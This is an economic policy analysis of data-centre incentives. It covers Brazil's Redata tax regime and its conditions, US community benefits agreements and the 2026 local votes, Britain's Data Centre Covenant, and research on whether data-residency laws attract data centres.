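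The scheme runs for five years, but under the bill only the relief from import duty lasted that long. The other tax relief ended on 31 December 2026, because Brazil is replacing PIS and Cofins with a new value-added tax and cutting IPI to zero on most goods. According to *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, a note by the law firm Machado Meyer, the combined benefits were strongest in 2026. The president signed the law with three and a half months of that year left.

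BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the conditions in the bill that the Senate sent to the president. The official record lists no veto. The conditions are similar to those in the 2025 measure, which Baker McKenzie's *Brazil Redata tax incentives for data center expansion* (2025) describes.

| Condition | 2025 measure | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic market | At least 10% of capacity | At least 10% of "effective supply" |
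| Research in Brazil | 2% of the value of equipment bought with tax relief | The same |
| Electricity | All from clean or renewable sources | All from renewable or low-emission sources |
| Water | At most 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour | The same |

The company must do the research with Brazilian universities, research institutes or certain public and non-profit bodies. In the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the poorer regions where Brazil has few data centres, the reserve and the research payment are each a fifth lower, at 8 per cent and 1.6 per cent.

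A company can avoid the reserve by spending another 10 per cent of the value of its equipment on research. The regional reduction covers the reserve and the ordinary research payment, but the text does not specify whether it covers this additional spending, so it is unclear whether a company in the Northeast would pay 10 per cent or 8. The conditions include no hiring quota or minimum share of Brazilian equipment.

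### A 100-megawatt example

Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt AI data centre and spends R$15 billion (roughly US$3 billion) on imported servers and chips that nobody makes in Brazil. Actual tax rates vary by product, so assume 10 per cent each for import duty, for IPI, and for PIS and Cofins together.

Without Redata, import duty and IPI would cost the company R$1.5 billion each, and it could not recover either. PIS and Cofins would cost another R$1.5 billion, but a company can normally deduct this from the PIS and Cofins it owes on its own sales. Relief from these two levies therefore saves only the interest on that money until the company can deduct it. If that takes a year and the company borrows at 12 per cent, the saving is R$180 million. A company that exports its services owes little PIS and Cofins on them, so it could wait much longer for the deduction and would gain more from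 the relief.

The research condition costs 2 per cent of R$15 billion, or R$300 million. The cost of the power condition depends on the price of suitable electricity. The site's computers use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year if they run constantly. If suitable power costs R$20 more per megawatt-hour, the company pays about R$88 million extra over five years.

The limit of 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour would allow the site about 44 million litres of water a year. Evaporative cooling commonly uses more than a litre per kilowatt-hour, over twenty times the limit, so the company would need a system that uses less water but more electricity. If that raises the site's power use by 5 per cent, the extra electricity would cost about R$55 million over five years at R$250 per megawatt-hour.

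| R$ million | Equipment bought in 2026 | Equipment bought in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Import duty saved | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| IPI saved | 1,500 | 0 |
| PIS and Cofins, cost of waiting saved | 180 | 0 |
| Research | −300 | −300 |
| Power and cooling | −143 | −143 |
| Net gain if 10% goes to Brazilian customers at the normal price | 2,737 | 1,057 |
| Net gain if the company pays the buy-out instead | 1,237 | −443 |

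The company that buys in 2027 does not lose out from the end of the IPI relief, since it would no longer owe IPI on most goods anyway. But it gains much less from joining Redata, because import duty is the only tax it still saves. The buy-out and the ordinary research payment together cost 12 per cent of the equipment's value, so the buy-out is worth paying only if the duty is higher than that. A company that wants to export everything therefore has a strong reason to buy its equipment before the end of 2026.

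Brazil has also long let importers apply for temporary duty reductions on machinery and technology with no Brazilian equivalent. A company that could get such a reduction would gain even less from Redata after 2026.

### What the 10 per cent covers

The 2025 measure and the February bill reserved 10 per cent of the capacity a company installs. The final text refers to "effective supply", which seems to mean the service customers receive. On that reading, if the 100-megawatt site sells only 60 megawatts of computing in its first year, the reserve would be 6 megawatts instead of 10.

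The February bill measured the reserve by revenue:

domestic share = revenue from Brazilian customers ÷ total revenue from the site

Measured this way, a discount for Brazilian customers makes the target harder to reach, because each hour of computing sold to them brings in less revenue. The company must sell them 10 per cent of its computing if they pay the same price as foreigners, about 18 per cent if they pay half as much, and about 5 per cent if they pay double. The conditions that BMA sets out include no price for domestic users, whereas Chile's lithium contracts contain a formula for one. A Brazilian university or start-up therefore gets no right to cheap computing, and the company can choose which Brazilian customers to serve, so one large bank could take the whole 10 per cent.

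The bill also let companies count computing they gave to research institutes or public bodies towards the 10 per cent reserve, at a higher rate that the government would set later. At a rate of two, a company could meet the whole reserve by giving away 5 per cent of its capacity. The rate may affect universities more than the 10 per cent figure does.

Independent auditors accredited by the government would check the donated computing every year. For computing the company sells, the revenue formula relies on its sales records, and regulations would set the details. Those regulations would need to require tracing the service to its final user, or a Brazilian reseller could buy the reserved 10 per cent and sell it abroad, just as Ghanaian resellers made imported goods count as local purchases.

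Even if no Brazilian customer wants the reserved computing, the law forbids a company to export it or keep it for its own use. The company has to leave it unused, give it away or pay the buy-out. Demand should seldom be that low. The explanation attached to the bill cites a finance ministry estimate that about 60 per cent of Brazil's digital workload runs on computers abroad.

The reserve will probably change nothing at many sites, because a data centre that serves Brazilian banks, shops and government offices may earn nearly all its revenue at home. It matters only at sites that would otherwise send more than 90 per cent of their services abroad, such as one built to train models for a foreign AI company. Even there, Brazilian customers who pay the market price gain access but no savings. Access is worth most when chips are scarce, or when a customer needs a fast response or must keep its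 data in the country.

### Weak penalties for the reserve

Under the February bill, a company that missed its research, power or water commitments would have to pay the suspended taxes, with interest and a fine for late payment. A company that missed the reserve would face a milder penalty, losing tax relief on new purchases until it corrected the problem. If it did not do so within 180 days of being notified, it would leave the scheme and could not rejoin for two years. Even then, it would keep the relief it had already received.

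The company in the example could therefore buy all its equipment in 2026, save about R$3.2 billion in taxes, and then export everything. It would lose out only when it replaced its servers. The tax authority assumes that companies replace a quarter of their equipment each year, which for this site means R$3.75 billion of purchases. Losing a 10 per cent duty exemption on those purchases would cost R$375 million a year, so ignoring the reserve would take four years to cost as much as the buy-out.

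The fines in Brazil's oil contracts were sometimes too severe for projects with no capable local supplier. The bill is too lenient, because a company can almost always find a Brazilian customer for computing if it lowers the price enough. A fine equal to the buy-out would give it a reason to lower the price.

The research condition is easier to enforce, since a company that doesn't pay risks losing its whole tax saving. In the example, Brazilian institutions receive R$300 million whatever happens to the computing. The bill required at least 40 per cent of the money to go to projects in the North, Northeast and Centre-West, and let companies pay it into a single private fund. As with Chile's lithium research, these institutions will probably benefit more reliably than local industry.

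### Import duty and the WTO case

Redata waives import duty only on equipment with no Brazilian equivalent. If a Brazilian factory makes a suitable storage unit, a data centre that imports a foreign one still pays the duty. With a duty of 10 per cent, the Brazilian factory can charge up to 10 per cent more than the foreign price before importing becomes cheaper. On R$3 billion of such equipment, the data centre would pay up to R$300 million more, partly to the treasury in duty and partly to Brazilian manufacturers in higher prices.

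The February bill limited how far this could help new manufacturers. The government could add products to the list of those eligible for the waiver, but it could not remove them. A Brazilian firm that learned to make a listed server would therefore get no protection from imports for data centres until the scheme ended. The rule gives investors certainty, but it denies protection to the new firms that the infant-industry argument is meant to help.

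Brazil had reason to avoid a direct requirement to buy Brazilian equipment. In 2013 the European Union complained to the WTO about several Brazilian tax incentives, and Japan followed in 2015. One incentive cut IPI on computers and other electronics if the manufacturer carried out set stages of production in Brazil. A WTO panel ruled against Brazil in August 2017, finding that imported products paid more tax than similar Brazilian ones and that some of the production stages required companies to use Brazilian components. The Appellate Body reversed parts of the ruling in December 2018 but upheld the main findings of discrimination. A year later Brazil replaced the tax cut with a credit linked to companies' spending on research.

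Redata gives its relief to the data centre's owner, who can use it on Brazilian or foreign equipment. Charging the normal duty on imports that compete with Brazilian products is ordinary tariff protection, which the WTO allows up to the ceiling each country has accepted. The reserve also looks safer than Indonesia's nickel export ban, because the WTO's rule against export restrictions covers goods, and computing sold over a network is a service. Global Trade Alert's *Brazil*, an entry in a database of trade policies, classes the 2025 measure as a trade-related investment measure, a category that does not imply a breach of any rule.

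The treatment of Manaus, an industrial zone in the Amazon with its own tax breaks, is more open to challenge. Redata's IPI relief excludes products made there, to protect those tax breaks. In the bill, the exclusion covered the types of equipment made in Manaus. An imported product of the same type would pay IPI, while the Manaus version would benefit from the zone's exemptions. This resembles the difference in treatment that the WTO panel objected to. IPI is also due to remain on these goods after 2026.

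Brazil would find it harder than Indonesia to delay a ruling. Brazil, the European Union, Japan and China all belong to the stopgap appeals arrangement that Indonesia declined to use. If one of the other three won a case against Redata, Brazil could not suspend the result by appealing.

### The government's estimates

The government estimated that Redata would cost R$5.2 billion in lost taxes in 2026 and about R$1 billion in each of the next two years. Lokmat Times' *Brazilian Chamber approves special tax regime for Data Centres* (2026) gives the total as R$7 billion. The 2026 figure assumes twelve months of relief at about R$440 million a month, of which IPI accounts for R$260 million and import duty for R$80 million. At that rate, relief for the three and a half months left in 2026 after the signing would cost about R$1.5 billion. The cost could be higher if companies postponed purchases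 until the law passed.

The tax authority called its estimate preliminary and said it had been given very little time. Brazil had no significant market for AI computing to draw data from, so the authority used private forecasts, interviews with data centre companies and figures from similar industries. It assumed that investment would grow by about 27 per cent a year.

The government projected up to R$2 trillion in private investment over ten years, according to Particle.news' news digest *Lula Signs Redata, a Tax-Incentive Regime to Attract Data Centers to Brazil*. That averages up to R$200 billion a year, and R$1 billion in lost duty would be half a per cent of R$200 billion. The site in the example would alone save R$1.5 billion in duty, more than the tax authority expects the whole country to lose in 2027.

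The two estimates are compatible if most of the investment comes late, if most of the equipment would have entered duty-free anyway, or if the tax authority left out investment that would not have happened without Redata. None of these explanations would make the R$2 trillion estimate reliable. Much of the money would also pay for imported chips, so it would not become income in Brazil.

The finance ministry calculates that running a data centre in Brazil costs 30 per cent more than abroad, mainly because of taxes on equipment. If so, Redata mostly removes a disadvantage that Brazil created itself. Slow tax refunds put local suppliers to Tanzania's mines at a similar disadvantage. Brazil could have cut the equipment taxes for every buyer without conditions, and from 2027 it will largely do so with IPI. Relief from the remaining import duty will then be almost the only incentive for companies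 to accept Redata's conditions.

### Gas, water and land

The most contested change between the 2025 measure and the law concerns electricity. Senator Laércio Oliveira, from the gas-producing state of Sergipe, proposed admitting "low-emission" sources alongside renewable ones. An earlier draft defined these as sources with little environmental impact and low greenhouse gas emissions, but senators removed the definition during the final debate. One senator said removing it would help hydroelectric dams.

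It also leaves room for natural gas, BMA points out. The mines and energy ministry will write the detailed rule, and the day after the vote its minister, Alexandre Silveira, argued publicly that gas should qualify. Senado Notícias, by contrast, lists hydroelectricity, biomass and biogas as the low-emission sources. The difference in emissions is large. If efficient gas plants supplied all the power for a 100-megawatt site, they would emit about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Brazil's energy planning agency expects data centres to need 5,600 megawatts by 2030 and 20,000 within ten years.

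The limit on water is strict, but it covers only the water a data centre uses for each unit of electricity. It doesn't limit how many data centres can open in one dry district, or count the water that power stations use. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports that critics also called the environmental safeguards vague and feared for the territories of Indigenous peoples, river communities and Quilombolas, the descendants of people who escaped slavery. The regional reduction could add to the pressure on such communities, many of which are in the North and Northeast, because companies that build there owe less computing and research money. The law sets no separate payment for people who live near a data centre.

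## American and British data centres: agreements with local communities

In the United States, unlike in Brazil, payments to the surrounding community are one of the main subjects of negotiation between data centre developers and local governments. Detailed federal rules are largely missing, as Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) points out, so developers usually have to negotiate with a city or county. The contracts researchers have found promise mostly money and few permanent jobs, and some towns give up far more in tax than they receive in payments.

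### Zoning, tax relief and contracts

A local government's strongest power is zoning, its rules on what owners may build where. Many zoning codes had no category for data centres, so a developer could sometimes build one "by right", with officials' approval but no public hearing. Councils that want more control often pass a moratorium, a temporary halt on new projects, and use the time to write an ordinance requiring a special permit for data centres. Of the 42 local measures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a September 2026 guide for local officials, 14 were moratoria and 23 were zoning ordinances. Thirty-three dated from 2026, six from 2025 and two from 2024.

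Towns attract developers mainly with tax relief. A data centre would normally owe annual property tax on its buildings and, in many states, on its servers. A local government can grant an abatement, which exempts some or all of the property's value from tax for a set period. The company often agrees to make a smaller payment in lieu of taxes.

The two sides can also sign a community benefits agreement for a single project, though many such contracts have names like "development agreement". A contract can set out what one company owes but does not bind the next company, whereas an ordinance covers every data centre in the town. Residents can comment on an ordinance before the council votes, and they usually have fewer chances to comment on a contract. Officials who had used both told the Federation of American Scientists that a contract cannot fix a gap in the zoning code.

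### The votes of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first US city to ban data centres by popular vote. The ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 per cent of voters backed a rule requiring the city to ask them before offering a data centre developer any tax incentive.

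On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

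The figure of 40 out of 41 probably overstates national opposition, because some of the questions were only advisory and a town is more likely to hold such a vote where opponents have already organised. Even so, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they would oppose a data centre in their own area, more than would oppose a nuclear plant, according to *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*, an opinion article by Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques (2026). State governments also tightened their rules. New York paused its environmental permits for large data centres for at least a year. Pennsylvania ended fast-track permits and non-disclosure agreements, and it will not review a project until the developer makes binding commitments.

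When one town refuses data centres, towns that still want them gain bargaining power. Suppose two identical towns want the same data centre, which would pay 10 million dollars a year in tax and cost its host 3 million in services and nuisance. Either town gains from any tax above 3 million. If the developer makes them compete, they can end up offering tax relief of nearly 70 per cent, which leaves the winner hardly better off than the loser. If one town bans data centres, the other can keep most of the 10 million, unless the developer has a third site. Most cities fail to use their bargaining power, which is greatest before they sign anything, according to speakers at a National League of Cities meeting in Lawrence (2026), in *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say*.

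### Ten contracts compared

Developers and officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, so few people outside the talks know what towns obtain. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes searching news reports for signs of a deal and filing public records requests for some of the contracts. By September the count had reached ten agreements between local governments and developers. These are not a random sample, since the least generous deals may be the hardest to find. The St. Louis terms were apparently still under negotiation.

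| Place | Payments promised | Tax relief | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | None in the contract | 150 expected |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years | At least 15 per phase |
| Pima County, Arizona | At the developer's discretion | None mentioned | Projections only |
| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year | 100% on each new building for 15 years | About 50, an estimate |
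| DeKalb, Illinois | None mentioned | Half the city's electricity tax for 20 years | None mentioned |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | About 200, with damages for a shortfall |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | 100% on equipment, falling to 75%, over 25 years | None mentioned |
| El Paso, Texas | None mentioned | 80% city property tax rebate | 50, with less relief for a shortfall |
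| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | Most of the tax on equipment for 15 to 20 years | 70, with extra payments for a shortfall |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None | None mentioned |

Nine of the ten contracts deal with tax and eight with payments, but only six mention water, six mention energy and five mention noise. Some promises are too vague to enforce. Marysville's developer need only cooperate on road and traffic problems in a "commercially reasonable manner". In Pima County, the developer decides whether to pay the sums it has projected, and the county has given up the right to ask a court to make the developer perform its side of the deal.

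According to the Federation of American Scientists' descriptions of the contracts in El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis, the company loses money if it hires too few people. This contradicts the Federation's conclusion that none of the ten contracts contains binding requirements on employment. However, none of the ten yet reserves a fixed share of jobs for local residents, as hiring quotas in mining do.

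Frederick County obtained some of the most specific terms. The developer will pay for named projects, including school renovations, fire engines and a training centre, and the county can move money between them without asking the company. Noise at the boundary may not exceed 55 decibels, although the zoning would allow 70. The developer will also pay for a county system to supply treated wastewater for cooling. Once the county has built it, the site's drinking water allowance falls from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day. The developer must also support a future state law that would tax data centre equipment.

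In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the site during construction. If it restricts the project later, it breaches the contract. The freeze protects the company against an obsolescing bargain. DeKalb went further and exempted its developer from any later city ordinance unless the developer accepts it.

### Lancaster's agreement

Lancaster signed its contract with the developers of two AI data centre campuses in late 2025. It is the only one of the ten contracts called a community benefits agreement. The developers must give 10 million dollars to a community foundation and 10 million dollars to a clean energy fund, each of which decides how to spend its money. They must also provide 250,000 dollars for planning. A letter of credit guarantees the payments even if the developers run short of money.

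The Lancaster site may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, or about 76,000 litres, and must have a closed-loop cooling system, which reuses the same water. The cap is fixed, whereas Brazil's limit rises with the electricity a site uses and would allow a 100-megawatt site about 120,000 litres a day. All of the Lancaster site's electricity must come from clean sources, and the developers must report every year how much they use and where they get it. They must also run a website where residents can ask questions. Anyone who buys the site must first take over these obligations.

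Other terms in Lancaster's contract are much weaker. It has no decibel limit, and the city can complain about noise only once every two years. The developers expect to employ 150 people, but a later hiring plan will set the share of local workers and the wages. A plan for disposing of old electronics will also come later. The city will negotiate both plans after giving the developers most of what they wanted, so it will have less to withhold if their proposals are poor.

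### Jobs and the tax relief behind them

Most of the jobs are in construction. The St. Louis developer projects 1,050 construction jobs and about 200 permanent ones, plus 176 in the surrounding community. If building takes two years, it provides 2,100 years of work. The permanent staff would take about ten and a half years to match that, so the permanent jobs would provide more work overall if the site stays open for decades.

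Skilled concrete workers typically make 28 to 32 dollars an hour, but on data centre construction sites they receive 45, plus 150 dollars a day, according to Dallas Federal Reserve figures cited by Sonnenfeld and colleagues. Such daily allowances usually go to workers living away from home, who probably spend much of their pay elsewhere. Around Peru's Yanacocha mine, by contrast, incomes rose because the mine bought from local firms year after year.

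Three projects have figures for both planned investment and permanent jobs. The British figures come from Clark (2026), *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

| Project | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marysville, Ohio | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
| El Paso, Texas (first phase) | $800 million | 50 | $16 million |
| Blyth, England | £10 billion | 400 | £25 million |

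The two American projects would therefore create about 0.05 and 0.06 permanent jobs for each million dollars invested. Warrenton's figure may be far lower. The city will issue 85 billion dollars in bonds to take formal ownership of the equipment and lease it back to the developer, which exempts the equipment from tax. The contract requires 70 jobs, so if the developer spends the full amount, there will be one job for every 1.2 billion dollars. (The bonds come to about 10 million dollars per resident, but under schemes of this type the company normally buys them itself, and the city does not have to repay them from its own funds.)

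El Paso's relief for the first phase is worth around 110 million dollars from the city and county together. This is 2.2 million per required job, or about 147,000 dollars per job per year over 15 years, well above the average wage of 100,000 that Warrenton requires. Relief for all the phases could reach 550 million dollars, while the goal for the whole development is still 50 full-time employees. Marysville's developer expects to need about the same number for a similar investment without any binding target, so the company in El Paso would probably have created nearly as many jobs without the requirement.

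In Marysville, the total payroll would be about 4 million dollars a year. If buildings account for 300 million dollars of the investment and would owe 2 per cent a year in tax, the exemption is worth 6 million dollars a year, of which the developer pays back about 1.2 million. If the developer would have built there anyway, local governments are giving up about 4.8 million dollars a year, which is more than the payroll.

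Whether the company would have come anyway is the main uncertainty in all these figures. Cedar Rapids expects a data centre to generate up to 1 billion dollars in property tax, of which the city will return an estimated 529 million. That leaves 471 million, and the community fund adds 18 million. Leaving aside the costs of hosting the site, the city should have refused the rebate if

chance of the company coming anyway × 1,000 > 471 + 18

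which means if that chance was above 49 per cent. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure, and the company has every reason to make it sound low.

In Festus, the developer's payments of $3 million a year, rising to $5 million, and a further $5 million for a fire station all depend on its receiving the tax abatement. Residents may therefore be paying for their own benefits through the tax revenue they give up. The Federation of American Scientists advises local governments to grant tax relief only if they can renegotiate it after five years, because the value of the sites may rise substantially.

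### Gifts and competition between towns

Some developers give money without any such contract. In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated 10 million dollars for a recreation centre with a lazy river (Hoplamazian 2026, *Want an Animal Shelter?*). The gift is about 0.02 per cent of the 43 billion dollars that the data centre nearby will cost. Brazil's law, by comparison, requires companies to spend 2 per cent of the value of their tax-free equipment on research. Compass Datacenters gave 15 million dollars for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint Development has proposed paying every household 10,000 dollars if it can build a data centre for Amazon. Some residents have called the offer a bribe.

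The cash offered in Hazle Township would reach pensioners and others who will never work at the site, and officials could not divert it. But only current households would receive it, while the noise and traffic may last for decades. A gift also lets the company choose the amount, which in Saline was tiny compared with the project.

Some local governments have raised substantial revenue by taxing data centres. Quincy, Washington, used the money to lower residents' property taxes, replace a hospital and upgrade its high school, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres supply as much as 31 per cent of local revenue, and the county has set aside 119.7 million dollars in case that revenue falls. These cases are better evidence for taxing data centres than for exempting them in return for a community fund. Other counties cannot count on the same demand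 as Loudoun, which has had an unusually dense fibre network since the internet company AOL arrived in 1997.

Contracts have a clear advantage over ordinary taxes because a town can use them to tie money to local needs and to demand limits on water use and noise. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* argues that public, legally enforceable agreements also let residents anticipate problems before construction starts. Lancaster and Frederick County both obtained such terms, in contracts that give no tax relief. A town that lacks the capacity to negotiate may still do better with a standard payment than with nothing.

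Critics reply that a contract covers one project and that a small group can make concessions on everyone else's behalf. AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* therefore prefers legislation. Some costs also fall on people outside the town that signs, who receive nothing from its fund. According to an independent monitor, data centres caused 63 per cent of the 2025–26 rise in the price of reserve generating capacity on PJM, the power grid that serves 13 states. That was about 9.3 billion dollars, and household bills rose by 1.5 to 5 per cent as a result.

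A town that bargains alone also has to worry about what its neighbours offer. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists that "incentives are necessary for data centers", but that is true for each town only as long as others offer them. A statewide minimum like Pennsylvania's would therefore help towns more than another round of private negotiations. Model texts can also help. *As data center backlash grows, a model law aims to give cities* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a model local law on permits, transparency and community benefits, which Climate Mayors, a network of city leaders, released in November.

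### Britain's covenant

Britain has set its terms nationally. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget on 28 October, contains five tests on electricity costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, but requires it only of "strategic" ones that want extra government help.

A strategic developer should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with "substantial investment" that depends on the size of the project. The money can go to local priorities such as transport, parks and town centres, and is on top of the payments that planning law requires. The jobs test resembles a traditional local content requirement in that developers should offer paid apprenticeships, give priority to British suppliers and technologies, and contribute to the development of British AI hardware.

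In return, the government offers a faster connection to the electricity grid, which can otherwise take years. Officials will reserve connections for strategic sites and reallocate capacity that other projects give up. Moving a project up the queue costs the treasury little, unlike an American tax abatement, but other projects may wait longer.

The covenant is voluntary, as Clark confirmed on 23 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), the government has not yet defined "strategic", and the covenant specifies no sums of money and no penalty for breaking a promise. Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, called it "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). The government could refuse a grid connection to a company with a poor plan. But it wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, and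 the country has only about 2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, so it may be reluctant to refuse anyone. The government will have less leverage once a site is connected.

Local councils in England also have less power to refuse a data centre than the towns that voted in Ohio. National policy directs them to give substantial weight to the country's need for data centres, and a developer can choose to have a minister decide its application instead. This limits how far councils can undercut one another, but residents negotiating a Local Benefit Plan may be unable to threaten to block the project.

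Earlier British schemes give some idea of the possible sums. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas with faster grid connections and cheaper power for data centres, and promised an initial 5 million pounds for local communities at each site. techUK's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* reports that the zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland, will have a community fund of up to 543 million pounds over 15 years, or about 36 million a year, and at least 50 apprenticeships.

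## Data storage rules and national agreements with AI companies

Britain offers some data centre developers a faster grid connection in return for local benefits. Under a data residency rule, companies get access to a country's customers in return for using local computing.

These rules vary a lot in strictness. According to *Data Localization* (Medine 2024), a Center for Global Development paper, Russia lets companies store Russians' personal data abroad only if they keep a copy in Russia. Algeria requires cloud companies to keep their equipment in the country. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require local storage, but a company that sends personal data to a country whose laws the EU has not approved must usually provide legal safeguards, such as special contracts, so some companies find it simpler to process the data in Europe.

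Besides building a local industry, governments use data storage rules to protect citizens' privacy, give their police access to data, or keep services running if an undersea cable fails. They can also use the rules as a threat. Vietnamese officials told Meta that it would have to store data locally only if it broke the country's laws on online content, according to a newspaper report that Medine cites.

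### Do stricter laws bring data centres?

The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026). They used a commercial property database to count the data centre sites that 158 countries gained each year from 2010 to 2024. An AI model rated each country's main privacy law from 0 (no restriction on sending personal data abroad) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 laws in a random sample.

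By the end of the period, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the GDPR, which is rated 4. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared these countries, before and after they adopted such a law, with countries that had not yet done so, much as Rexer compared Nigerian oil fields before and after a sale.

| Countries | Sites gained per year before the law | Extra sites per year after it | Standard error |
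|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Industries close to consumers | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Industries far from consumers | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Higher GDP | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lower GDP | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Larger population | 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Smaller population | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average effect is positive, but its standard error is larger than the estimate, so the effect could be zero. The clearest response is in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers and therefore handle a lot of personal data. The evidence for rich countries is weaker. In a January draft, Kässi and Lehdonvirta also reported a larger response in populous countries, but the estimate in their April version is too uncertain to support this.

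Comparing six groups makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance. When Kässi and Lehdonvirta corrected for this, the results for consumer-facing and rich countries were no longer statistically significant. Both became significant again when they capped the most extreme yearly counts.

Other checks support the finding. Cryptocurrency mines handle no personal data, and their number did not rise after the laws changed, so a general drive to attract data centres probably does not explain the results. Stricter laws were associated with larger effects, and neighbouring countries did not lose sites. But a government may pass a privacy law together with other digital policies, and the study cannot fully separate their effects.

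The study covers general privacy laws, and most of the laws it rates as strict set conditions on data transfers instead of banning them. It leaves out rules for single industries, such as the Indian central bank's requirement that payment companies keep their data in India. India's general privacy law rates only 1 on the scale. The results therefore provide little evidence about a strict requirement to store all data domestically.

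Kässi and Lehdonvirta calculate that consumer-facing countries would have about 22 per cent fewer sites without the laws. The extra sites would bring few jobs. If each employed about 50 people, as the developer in Marysville, Ohio, expects, 1.3 extra sites a year would add about 65 permanent jobs a year across a whole country.

### Less computing, but more of it at home

Earlier studies had found that the GDPR led companies to use less computing, because it made data more expensive to handle. Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain how this can happen while local data centres multiply. In their model, companies can rent computing abroad or pay a higher price for it at home, and the law makes them do a certain share at home. The average price they pay is

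average price = foreign price + required home share × (home price − foreign price)

A stricter law raises the average price, so companies buy less computing in total. The amount they buy at home can rise or fall, because it is a larger required share of a smaller total.

Suppose companies would buy 100 units of computing abroad at a price of 1, and that the amount they buy is inversely proportional to the square of the price. The table shows what happens when domestic computing costs 1.5 and when it costs 3.

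| Required home share | Total, home price 1.5 | Of which at home | Total, home price 3 | Of which at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 83 | 17 | 51 | 10 |
| 50% | 64 | 32 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 51 | 41 | 15 | 12 |

In the model, a stricter law always increases local computing when it is only moderately expensive. When it costs three times as much, local computing peaks at a required share of 50 per cent and then declines, just as a stricter rule on car parts can reduce local content. Consistent with the model, the response was larger in countries that generate a lot of electricity, where power is probably cheaper. Many of these countries are also rich, so the effects of cheap power and wealth are hard to separate.

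If the home price is 1.5 times the world price and the required share is 50 per cent, companies pay 25 per cent more per unit and use 36 per cent less. In mining, the owner and the treasury share the extra cost. Under a data residency rule, much of it falls on local companies that need computing and on their customers, unless the cloud company accepts a lower profit.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta also point out that training the most advanced AI models requires specialised chips that only some places have. A data residency rule may therefore move the processing of customers' records into a country that still depends on AI models trained abroad.

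### Who runs the data centres

A country does not necessarily control the data centres within its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects, some of them only planned, in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects were worth 360 billion dollars in total. The paper recorded who operated each one, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024.

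| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run a minority of the projects, but theirs tend to be the largest. They account for about three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. All these figures are rough because the data has large gaps. Projects in China are especially likely to be missing, and many planned projects had not yet announced an operator.

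How much the operator's nationality matters depends on the purpose of the rule. The United States can order American companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad, so keeping citizens' records in a local data centre run by one of them does not put the records beyond the American government's reach. A government that mainly wants construction work may care less who the operator is, just as a foreign-owned factory can add more local value than a locally owned trader. But the main processors were American designs in every AI project where Richardson and colleagues could identify them, so much of the money spent on those projects probably left the host country.

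Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks in 12 per cent of the localised projects, or about 93 of them. The most common causes were politics or regulation in the host country and a shortage of money, power, skilled people or chips. Russia had the highest rate, at 36 per cent, followed by Malaysia and Pakistan at 30 per cent. The rate was 25 per cent in the Netherlands (where environmental rules were the usual obstacle), 21 per cent in Nigeria and 10 per cent in India.

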